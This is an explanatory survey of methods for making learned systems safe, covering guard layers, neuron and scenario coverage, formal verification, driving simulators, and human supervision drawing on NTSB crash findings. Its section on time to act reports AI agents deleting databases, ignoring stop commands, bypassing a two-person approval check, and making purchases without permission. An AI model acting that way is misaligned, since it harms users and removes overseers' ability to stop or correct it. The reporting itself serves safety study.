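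A guard for a car needs the positions of obstacles, and finding them may itself require a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and suggest layers of guards, with simpler ones checking the more complex ones and conventional software at the bottom. They also suggest using components that work in different ways and limiting each component to very narrow operating conditions.

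Two components that work differently can still fail together. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if they failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of road scenes are hard, and two vision systems each miss an obstacle in 10 percent of the hard scenes and never in the easy ones. Each fails in one scene in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all scenes, both would fail in one scene in a million. If their failures are independent only within the hard scenes, both fail in one in 10,000, 100 times as often.

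Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can show that such joint failures are rare enough for an aircraft, because measuring a very low rate takes as long for joint failures as for any other kind. A guard that uses learned perception can still make a car much safer, but engineers can't justify a safety claim by multiplying two small failure rates together.

Guards can also interfere with the system they protect, which is why Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in Tempe. A medical chatbot's guard could be an ordinary program that tells people to call an ambulance whenever they mention chest pain. It would work however badly the language model behaved, but it wouldn't help a man who is having a heart attack and mentions only heartburn.

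## Coverage measures, formal proof and simulated environments

No company can run enough random trials to show that a failure is extremely rare. Engineers can also use computers to choose tests that differ from one another, prove that certain failures are impossible, or simulate dangerous situations without hurting anyone.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that ran in at least one test. If a rule about cyclists is in lines 200 to 220 and no test ran those lines, the testers know they haven't tested the rule. A neural network's program multiplies, adds and compares numbers in much the same order for every picture, and whatever it has learned about cyclists is in the numbers rather than in particular lines of code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested a range of networks and found that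 a single random input ran 100 percent of the code in most of them.

They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines its inputs into one output number, and a test set covers it if at least one test pushes that output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

The random inputs that ran all the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons.

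The program DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and cause disagreement among several networks trained separately for the same task. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to check the answers by hand. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, taking on average less than a second per error on an ordinary laptop. One network steered correctly round a left-hand bend, but when the picture was slightly darker it steered to the right and hit the guardrail. The method can't find an error that all the networks share.

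### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

DeepXplore searched directly for disagreements as well as for neuron coverage, so its success doesn't show that coverage is useful. Later studies examined coverage separately. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test inputs with the number of faults each set revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one measure of robustness.

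Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison of coverage-driven tests with gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input so that the network's error grows fastest. The coverage-driven tests again found fewer defects. However, retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so the two approaches may find different kinds of defects.

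A narrower measure did better in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which counted only "critical pathways" through a network. In every model it studied, tests that covered more of these pathways failed more often. Because the method looks for pathways connected with failures, this result supports aiming tests at suspicious parts of a network, but not activating as many neurons as possible. The debate over coverage continues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a newer version of neuron coverage that is measured layer by layer.

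*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation for the poor results. Unlike a variable in an ordinary program, a neuron has no clear meaning, so activating it may have nothing to do with the property that testers care about. Neuron coverage also doesn't require testers to try different combinations of active neurons. In the invented mole classifier that scored borders and ink marks, suppose that one neuron detects an irregular border and another detects ink. A single photograph of a marked cancer activates both, which gives 100 percent neuron coverage, and the faulty model that relies only on ink classifies it correctly. The model fails when only the border neuron is active, a case the photograph doesn't cover.

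### Combinations of scenario factors

Scenario coverage applies the same idea to the world outside the network. Testers list the factors that describe a driving situation, such as weather, light, road layout and what the nearest pedestrian is doing. They choose a few values for each factor and measure the share of combinations their tests cover. Because the factors have plain meanings, testers can see from a gap in coverage which test to run next.

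The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per test, 1,000 computers could run them all in about a week. With 20 such factors, the same computers would need about 180,000 years.

A less demanding target is to cover every pair of values, such as "night" with "rain". Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, and a well-designed set of a few dozen tests covers them all. Those tests can still miss a failure that needs three conditions, as Waymo's collision after a police officer's directions did.

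A scenario coverage score of 100 percent means only that the tests covered everything on the testers' list. If nobody listed "vehicle towed backwards at an angle", the tests can reach full coverage without including one. Scenario coverage also gives a combination that occurs daily the same weight as one that occurs once a century, so it can't be converted into a failure rate.

### Known and unknown situations in ISO 21448

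ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Bensalem and colleagues explain that these hazards come from limited performance or an incomplete specification. The standard divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car on a dry road | Fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian from the camera |
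| Unknown | A strange vehicle that nobody has tested but the car would avoid | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, before December 2023 |

A situation can change category even if nothing on the road changes. The pickup became a known unsafe situation when Waymo investigated the Phoenix collisions, and presumably a known safe one after the fix. Engineers try to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe categories until the remaining risk is acceptable. When they know a situation is unsafe, they can improve the car or exclude the situation from its operating conditions.

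Tests can't directly measure how many unknown unsafe situations remain. To write a test, someone has to describe the situation, so it is already known. A long drive on public roads may reveal an unknown situation, but it doesn't directly show how many others it missed.

Engineers can indirectly estimate the chance that the next mile will bring a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate puts it at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. Suppose the engineers fixed nothing until the two hypothetical cars had each driven 30 million miles. The car with 10,000 kinds of failure would have shown about 30 kinds, nearly all of them once, which suggests one new kind per million miles. The car with ten kinds would have shown about 1.5 of them exactly once, which suggests one per 20 million miles. Both estimates match the failure rates that remain after the repairs.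 But the rule works only for a random sample of miles from the same conditions as future use, so engineers can't apply it to tests they picked themselves. It also doesn't identify the unknown failures.

### How a verifier works

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing examples. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to return either a proof that the output for every permitted input meets the condition, or a counterexample, a permitted input whose output doesn't. Sometimes it runs out of time and returns neither. A proof covers even the permitted inputs that no tester would have thought of.

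The simplest method, interval bounds, follows a whole range of inputs through the network. Suppose a tiny network receives a sensor reading x and has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

Its output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2, and the car brakes if y is above zero. The engineers want to prove that it brakes for every reading x within 0.1 of 0.6. For x between 0.5 and 0.7, h₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, which completes the proof.

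Now they check every reading from 0 to 1. Here h₁ can be as low as 0 and h₂ as high as 0.5, so the lower bound on y is 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. This bound is too low to prove that the network always brakes, but it isn't a counterexample, because no single reading gives both values. The verifier can split the range in two. From 0 to 0.5, h₂ is always 0, so y is at least 0.2. From 0.5 to 1, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.2. Together, these two bounds prove that the network brakes for every reading in the range.

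Real verifiers calculate tighter bounds, but they may still need a huge number of splits. A neuron of this type is either off, with an output of zero, or on, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns. Good bounds can rule out vast numbers of patterns at once, though probably not for every network. Researchers can translate 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every case of 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a method that does this.

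### What verifiers could handle in 2026

In an annual competition, research teams run their verifiers on shared problems, with time limits typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It solved all 100 problems based on 3-SAT, so a type of problem that is hard in the worst case can be manageable in many other cases. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, solved 3,108.

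The table gives the winner's results on some of the problems.

| Problem | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for chatbot messages | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

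The aircraft networks advise pilots which way to turn. When researchers first verified them, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems within about two minutes each. Many of these problems cover wide ranges of positions and speeds, so the proofs apply much more broadly than proofs about small changes to one example.

Formal proof is sometimes possible for a large network, as the photograph classifier shows. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify, and the competition used very small ones. Alpamayo R1, the driving model whose predicted paths shifted in simulated fog, has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as those transformers.

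Verifiers also have bugs. The winner gave one wrong answer, and 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers accept a reported proof unless some tool finds a counterexample, which makes wrong proofs hard to catch. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the set's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples. A tool could therefore have reported proofs it didn't have without losing points. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they may not hold very close to the boundary, where rounding can change the answer.

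### Robust pictures and missed pedestrians

Most of the competition's image problems concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to a chosen picture don't change the network's answer. Engineers can state this exactly, because they pick the picture, its correct label and the size of the changes. But a proof for 1,000 pictures of pedestrians doesn't cover the next pedestrian, whose picture will almost certainly differ from all of them by more than the permitted amount. A verifier may also prove that small changes don't alter a wrong answer, such as labelling a woman pushing a bicycle as a cyclist.

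To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical description of every camera picture that contains a pedestrian. No agreed description exists, and if one did, engineers could use it as the detector and wouldn't need the network. Bensalem and colleagues point out that an error rate for object detection is fairly easy to specify, such as missing fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. But checking that rate requires labelled pictures from the right conditions, so it has to be done by statistical testing.

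The same difficulty affects text. In the chatbot problem, a program turns each message into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether a small network gives the right answer at every point in a box that contains several rewordings of the message. The winning verifier found counterexamples for 61 percent of the boxes. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, and a patient may use a rewording outside the box.

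Researchers have partly avoided this difficulty by attaching a picture generator to the network. In one set of problems, the generator produces a picture from five numbers that describe the distance to a vehicle and features of the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier only has to consider ranges for five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The winner solved 20 of the 21 problems. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can make within those ranges, but not real scenes that it can't make.

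Proof is most useful for small components whose inputs have clear meanings. Rueß and Burton express the safety of an emergency brake as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is a set of known safe states. This means that a car in S when the brake activates stays in S. Engineers might well prove this for a braking program that receives correct positions and speeds. The proof would not protect a pedestrian whom the vision network failed to detect, because the program would not receive that pedestrian's position.

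### How driving simulators produce sensor data and traffic

Engineers can test the vision network, the braking program and the rest of the car together in a driving simulator. At each time step, the simulator works out what the sensors would detect, passes this to the driving software, and moves the simulated car according to the software's steering and braking commands. It may draw the camera picture from a three-dimensional model, as a video game does, and use a generative model to make the picture look more realistic. It may also rebuild a real street from recordings. For lidar, it calculates where each laser pulse would land and how much rain or a dark surface would weaken the reflection.

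The other road users in a simulation can repeat recorded movements, follow written rules, or behave as a model trained on real traffic predicts. Recorded traffic is realistic until the simulated car does something that the original car didn't. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind doesn't react and hits it, causing a false alarm. Rule-based drivers do react, but if they always leave plenty of room, they may hide a failure that would occur among real drivers.

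### Comparing simulated and real results

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, 132 of which compared the two directly. Most studies measured how well simulation matched reality in sensor data or perception results (107 studies) or in driving behaviour (96). Fewer measured vehicle dynamics such as acceleration (37) or safety outcomes such as collisions (34), and only three measured all four.

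A simulator can closely match reality on one measure and still give the wrong test result. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. It needs 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres, so it stops in time. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later, the car travels another 2 metres and hits the pedestrian, however realistic the simulated images were. Unrealistic images, on the other hand, may have no effect on the car's behaviour. The review could not establish how many studies had traced a difference between simulation and reality from the sensors to the test result.

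An earlier experiment tried to separate the causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles and ran matching tests in four ways:

- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data
- with the real car receiving real sensor data, to which the researchers had added virtual obstacles
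- entirely in reality

Simulation alone understated how much the real car's behaviour varied. Differences in what the car sensed affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. The tests with virtual obstacles in real sensor data came closest to reality. Full-size cars on public roads may not follow the same pattern, but unrealistic sensor data was also a problem in the Volkswagen tests with simulated rain.

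Running more simulations measures the failure rate in the simulator more precisely, but doesn't correct this kind of error. Using several simulators may not help, since they can share the same mistake. One remedy in the review is to repeat some of the simulated tests in reality. Suppose a car stops on average 5.0 metres short of a pedestrian in 100,000 simulated runs. Engineers repeat 200 of those runs on a track with a dummy, and the real car stops 0.6 metres closer on average than it did in simulation. Their corrected estimate for all the runs is 4.4 metres. This correction works well for averages if the 200 runs are typical, but 200 runs are far too few to check a failure that happens once in a million runs.

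### Concentrating on rare dangers

Simulation can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed when engineers know which rare event to test. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles, and engineers simulate 3,000 different cut-ins without a collision. This shows with 95 percent confidence that the car collides in fewer than one in 1,000 cut-ins, and therefore that cut-ins cause fewer than one collision per 100 million miles. Showing this on the road would take about 300 million miles of driving, but the simulations, at a minute each, would take 50 hours on one computer.

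The result depends on an accurate frequency of cut-ins, a realistic mixture of them, and an accurate simulator. If the real car would collide in one cut-in out of 100 and the simulator doesn't reproduce those collisions, the true rate is one collision per 10 million miles, ten times the supposed limit. The calculation also covers only cut-ins. To make a claim about the whole car, the company would have to add up the risk from every kind of danger, including those nobody has listed.

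A simulator can be much less accurate if it is used to find faults than if it is used to show that none remain, because engineers can check a suspected failure on a track or by examining the code. A simple simulator that didn't model cameras or lidar could have exposed Uber's rule about discarding an object's earlier positions by sending the planning software an object that crossed the road while its label kept changing. Running the test would have taken almost no effort, but someone at Uber would have had to think of it first.

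## People who supervise automated systems

Since testing cannot find every fault, companies often assign a person to watch an AI component and correct its mistakes. For example, a driver watches a car that steers itself, and a radiologist checks a program's reading of a mammogram. Lawmakers rely on the same idea. The EU's AI Act, cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. But *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) accuses companies and commentators of mentioning a "human in the loop" to reassure people, without evidence that the human has any effect.

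To prevent harm, a supervisor must be watching the system, understand what it is doing, be able to tell when it is wrong, and have the time and means to act. If each of these four conditions holds in 90 percent of the cases where the previous ones do, the supervisor catches about 66 percent (0.9⁴) of the system's errors.

Suppose a self-steering car starts drifting towards a barrier. One driver doesn't see the barrier because the car has steered well for months and he has stopped checking the road. This is automation complacency. A second driver sees the barrier but waits for the car to correct its course, because she doesn't know that the automatic steering has switched itself off. This is mode confusion, in which a person misjudges what the automation is doing. A third driver is watching and knows that the steering is on, but he believes the dashboard, which wrongly shows a clear lane ahead.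 This is automation bias, in which a person accepts a wrong output.

The two problems need different remedies. An alarm that makes people look up would help the complacent driver but not the one who trusts the dashboard more than his own eyes. Real cases often involve both, and crash investigators tend to use the broader word "overreliance".

### Bainbridge on reliable automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why supervision is likely to fail when it matters most. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations that nobody foresaw. These are the hardest tasks, but an operator who rarely takes over loses skill through lack of practice. Someone who hasn't been controlling a plant or an aircraft also has to work out what state it is in before acting. Because more reliable automation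 leaves its supervisors less prepared, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

She also thought that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Cummings reports a similar finding in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Her team measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and found that, on average, it fell after about 20 minutes. Those people were doing the driving themselves, and a supervisor has even less to do.

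Bainbridge warned that the operators of her day had learned their skills by hand, before automation, and that their successors would not have the same skills. A more recent study suggests that even people who learned by hand may get worse once they have automated help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, when doctors were using it for some patients but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed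 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, which would be easier to reverse.

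### Whether the supervisor is watching

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes from early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the car's speed on certain highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but have to keep watching the road. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

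In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the driver could have seen the stopped Honda for about 12 seconds. He spent most of the last five seconds looking at the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

A camera on the steering column was tracking his eyes. Ford had programmed the system to alert a driver who looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The system therefore classified him as attentive up to the impact. Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds out of every 5.1, or 96 percent of the time, without getting an alert. The San Antonio driver got two alerts for longer glances away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

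In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A photograph from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and found that the system classified looking at a phone there as looking at the road. Her estimated blood alcohol level was also about twice the legal limit, and she was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She might well have crashed without automation, so the San Antonio crash is better evidence about supervision.

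Overreliance had also contributed to every earlier partial-automation crash that the NTSB investigated. The operator in Tempe, who was streaming a television show, fits the same pattern. Crash rates are a better guide than these investigations, which leave out the trips on which a driver looked up in time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW models from model years 2013 to 2019 with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not crash less often, but the study doesn't show that partial automation made them more dangerous.

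### Why the catch rate depends on the system

It is tempting to estimate the safety of a supervised system by multiplying its error rate by the share of errors that the supervisor misses. If the system's error rate is e and the supervisor catches a share c of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is

e × (1 − c)

The formula is correct, but c usually changes when e does, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In one laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched very short clips of road scenes, and only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard. They missed 57 percent of the hazards, although these were sudden and obvious. In another experiment, half the scenes contained a hazard and people were right 80 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the second experiment used clip lengths chosen to produce that score.

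Suppose a program that reads scans makes an error on one scan in 50, and a doctor catches 80 percent of the errors. Engineers then halve the program's error rate. The table uses the laboratory figures to illustrate what could happen.

| | Program's errors | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1 in 50 | 80% | 1 in 250 |
| Improved program, if the doctor stays as alert | 1 in 100 | 80% | 1 in 500 |
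| Improved program, if the doctor becomes less alert | 1 in 100 | 43% | 1 in 175 |
| Much better program, if the doctor catches nothing | 1 in 500 | 0% | 1 in 500 |

If the doctor is less alert, patients are worse off even though the program is twice as good. A large enough improvement avoids this problem. The original program and its doctor together let through one error in 250 scans, so any program that makes fewer errors than that is safer even if nobody checks its work. The dangerous range is where a system works well enough that people stop checking it but not well enough to be safe unchecked. Partial driving automation is probably in that range.

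A driver and a camera can also fail together, as two vision systems can, because fog may hide a pedestrian from both.

### Understanding what the automation is doing

Ford designed its cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford's engineers worried that the sensors would mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars and that the sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Below 65 mph, the cruise control can respond to stopped vehicles. The owner's manual didn't mention the difference. The Mach-E also has automatic emergency braking, which operates at higher speeds, but Ford didn't expect it to recognise a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes.

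A driver who had often felt the car slow down behind stopped traffic at 50 mph could reasonably expect the same at 75. Even an attentive driver wouldn't discover the mistake until the car failed to brake. The San Antonio driver doesn't seem to have made this mistake, since the NTSB found evidence that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. It attributed his inattention to complacency.

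Many owners have a much vaguer idea of what their cars can do. One survey covered people whose cars had partial automation from three manufacturers. None of the cars was self-driving, but the share of people who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one manufacturer to 52 percent for another.

Professionals can be confused too. Cummings flew F-18 fighters for the US Navy. In these planes, a computer translates the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. She told Physics Today that during her three years on the F-18, an average of one person a month died, always because of a problem between human and machine. "You're not sure who's in control," she said. This is her recollection, not an accident statistic, but the pilots were highly trained and had every reason to pay attention.

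### Recognising a wrong answer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists notice wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk and showed them the category that an AI system had supposedly suggested for each one. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

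| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were looking at the images and didn't have to react at highway speed, so the kind of complacency seen in drivers can't explain much of the drop. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the mammograms, and a wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Five very experienced radiologists are also too few for a precise figure.

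Accepting advice without much thought is often sensible. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) points out that quick judgement works well for experienced people in simple, familiar situations. If a program is right 99 times out of 100 and a doctor alone is right 90 times, a doctor who always follows the program will do better than one who never does. But it is hard to know when not to follow the program, because a wrong suggestion usually looks just like a right one.

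Asking people to approve each step doesn't guarantee that they think about it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. After approving a long series of requests, users stop paying close attention to them.

### Time and means to act

A driver who has been looking elsewhere reacts more slowly after looking back. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds before a potential collision, just as the driver's eyes returned to the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 17 metres in that extra half-second.

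A supervisor who is able to act may still act wrongly. For example, a remote assistant may give a driverless car the wrong answer, or a driver may override a car that was doing nothing dangerous. In 2026, a runaway Tesla killed a grandmother in her home. Federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the self-driving software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

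AI agents that work on computers can leave their users almost no time to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap. It examines what the people involved could know, see, stop and undo. The table lists five of the 12 kinds.

| What the user could not do | Incidents | Reported example |
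|---|---|---|
| Know where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | ChatGPT invented newspaper articles and credited them to real reporters |
| See what the agent was doing | 38 | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs |
| Stop it in time | 60 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Make an attempted stop work | 42 | An agent ignored repeated commands from its user's phone and deleted more than 200 emails |
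| Undo the damage | 42 | An agent clearing temporary files deleted an entire drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin |

In 453 of the incidents, the user took part in each step, and in the other 242 the agent worked on its own for longer. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups, but they took different forms. A user can argue with a chatbot that is wrong, but an agent that is wrong may already have changed a file, spent money or affected a stranger. One agent, while testing what it could do with a booking system, removed another person from a waiting list and could not put them back.

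Requiring a second person's approval didn't always help. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to a live system. Its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the requirement, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can do about a failure depends critically on how a company sets up the agent, not only on the underlying model. This is plausible. OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 without permission, which an agent that could only list prices could not have done. But the incident records don't include comparisons of the same model on the same task under different set-ups, and the more autonomous agents are mostly newer.

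The counts cover what journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Of the 60 cases in which users had no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy, but that is partly because users of less autonomous agents were, by definition, present at every step. A check of records outside the search found relevant incidents in 8.2 percent of them, which suggests that the search missed about 230. Most of the incidents involved software that could not have killed anyone, but two lessons still apply to safety-critical systems. A stop button is useful only if it works before the harm occurs, and an irreversible action needs a check beforehand.

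### People and AI compared with the better of the two

A supervisor can miss many errors and still be worth having. The largest comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments that measured how people, AI systems and the two together performed on the same task. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

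Combinations of people and AI did worse on decision tasks, such as classifying images, than the better of the two did alone. They seemed to do slightly better on creation tasks, such as writing, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved the result by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, adding people worsened it by 0.54 standard deviations.

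A competent person can make a more accurate system worse by overruling it. Suppose a program answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the person checking it would get 80 right alone. The person overrules the program 12 times, correcting five errors but replacing seven right answers with wrong ones, so the final score is 88. To improve on the program, the person has to be right more than half the times they overrule it, which is hard for someone who is less accurate overall.

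Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow directly from these results. If the program in the example improves from 70 correct answers to 90, the combination may score lower than the program alone but still higher than it did before. The calculation about scans shows how an improvement could lower the combined score, but Vaccaro and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens.

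The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's. If AI is now better than people at more tasks, adding a person is likely to produce worse results than the AI alone in more cases. But most of the experiments measured average accuracy, which would not show whether a person prevented a few disasters. In a safety-critical system, preventing those disasters could make a person valuable even if they slightly lowered the average.

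### Keeping supervisors alert and in practice

Some of Ford's monitoring faults have known remedies. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, requires cars with top ratings to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. They must also detect phone use near the top of the steering wheel. The Ford driver in San Antonio would have exceeded the 10-second limit. Another warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, though, because the Ford driver had already had two. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes the automation was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings, according to Wang and colleagues. A stronger measure is for the car to slow down or stop when the driver keeps ignoring warnings, which BlueCruise does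 after a series of alerts. Even so, cameras that track where drivers look can't detect whether they are thinking about what they see.

More alerts can also make things worse. In 2010, an Airbus flying from Singapore to Sydney had a major engine failure, and so many uncoordinated alarms went off that Cummings compares the cockpit to "a Las Vegas showroom". Designers have to decide in advance which alarms matter most, since the crew will have no time to do it during an emergency.

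Training helps with known faults, because people can rehearse them in a simulator. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need general strategies for working out what has gone wrong. Regular practice without the automation would keep their skills fresh. Employers can also plant errors to make supervisors more alert. For example, airport scanners insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, so screeners see far more weapons than passengers carry. Mitchell and colleagues propose further measures for AI agents, including rotating supervisors and slowing people down at important decisions. These ideas from research on older kinds of automation are reasonable, but they still need testing with agents.

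Another approach is to give people more to do. The NTSB cites research on cars that share the steering with the driver instead of holding the centre of the lane by themselves. These cars follow the lane less precisely, but their drivers stay more engaged. Engineers can go further and reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the software monitors. Automatic emergency braking works this way, and research shows that it reduces crashes. The driver stays in practice, and the monitoring doesn't lapse through boredom. A new US standard requires automatic braking to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculates that if such brakes had come on at the same distance in a car doing 74 mph, it would have hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. The lower speed would have cut the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent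 to less than 1 percent.

Breast cancer screening shows that a person and an AI can also work well together when the AI gives advice. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

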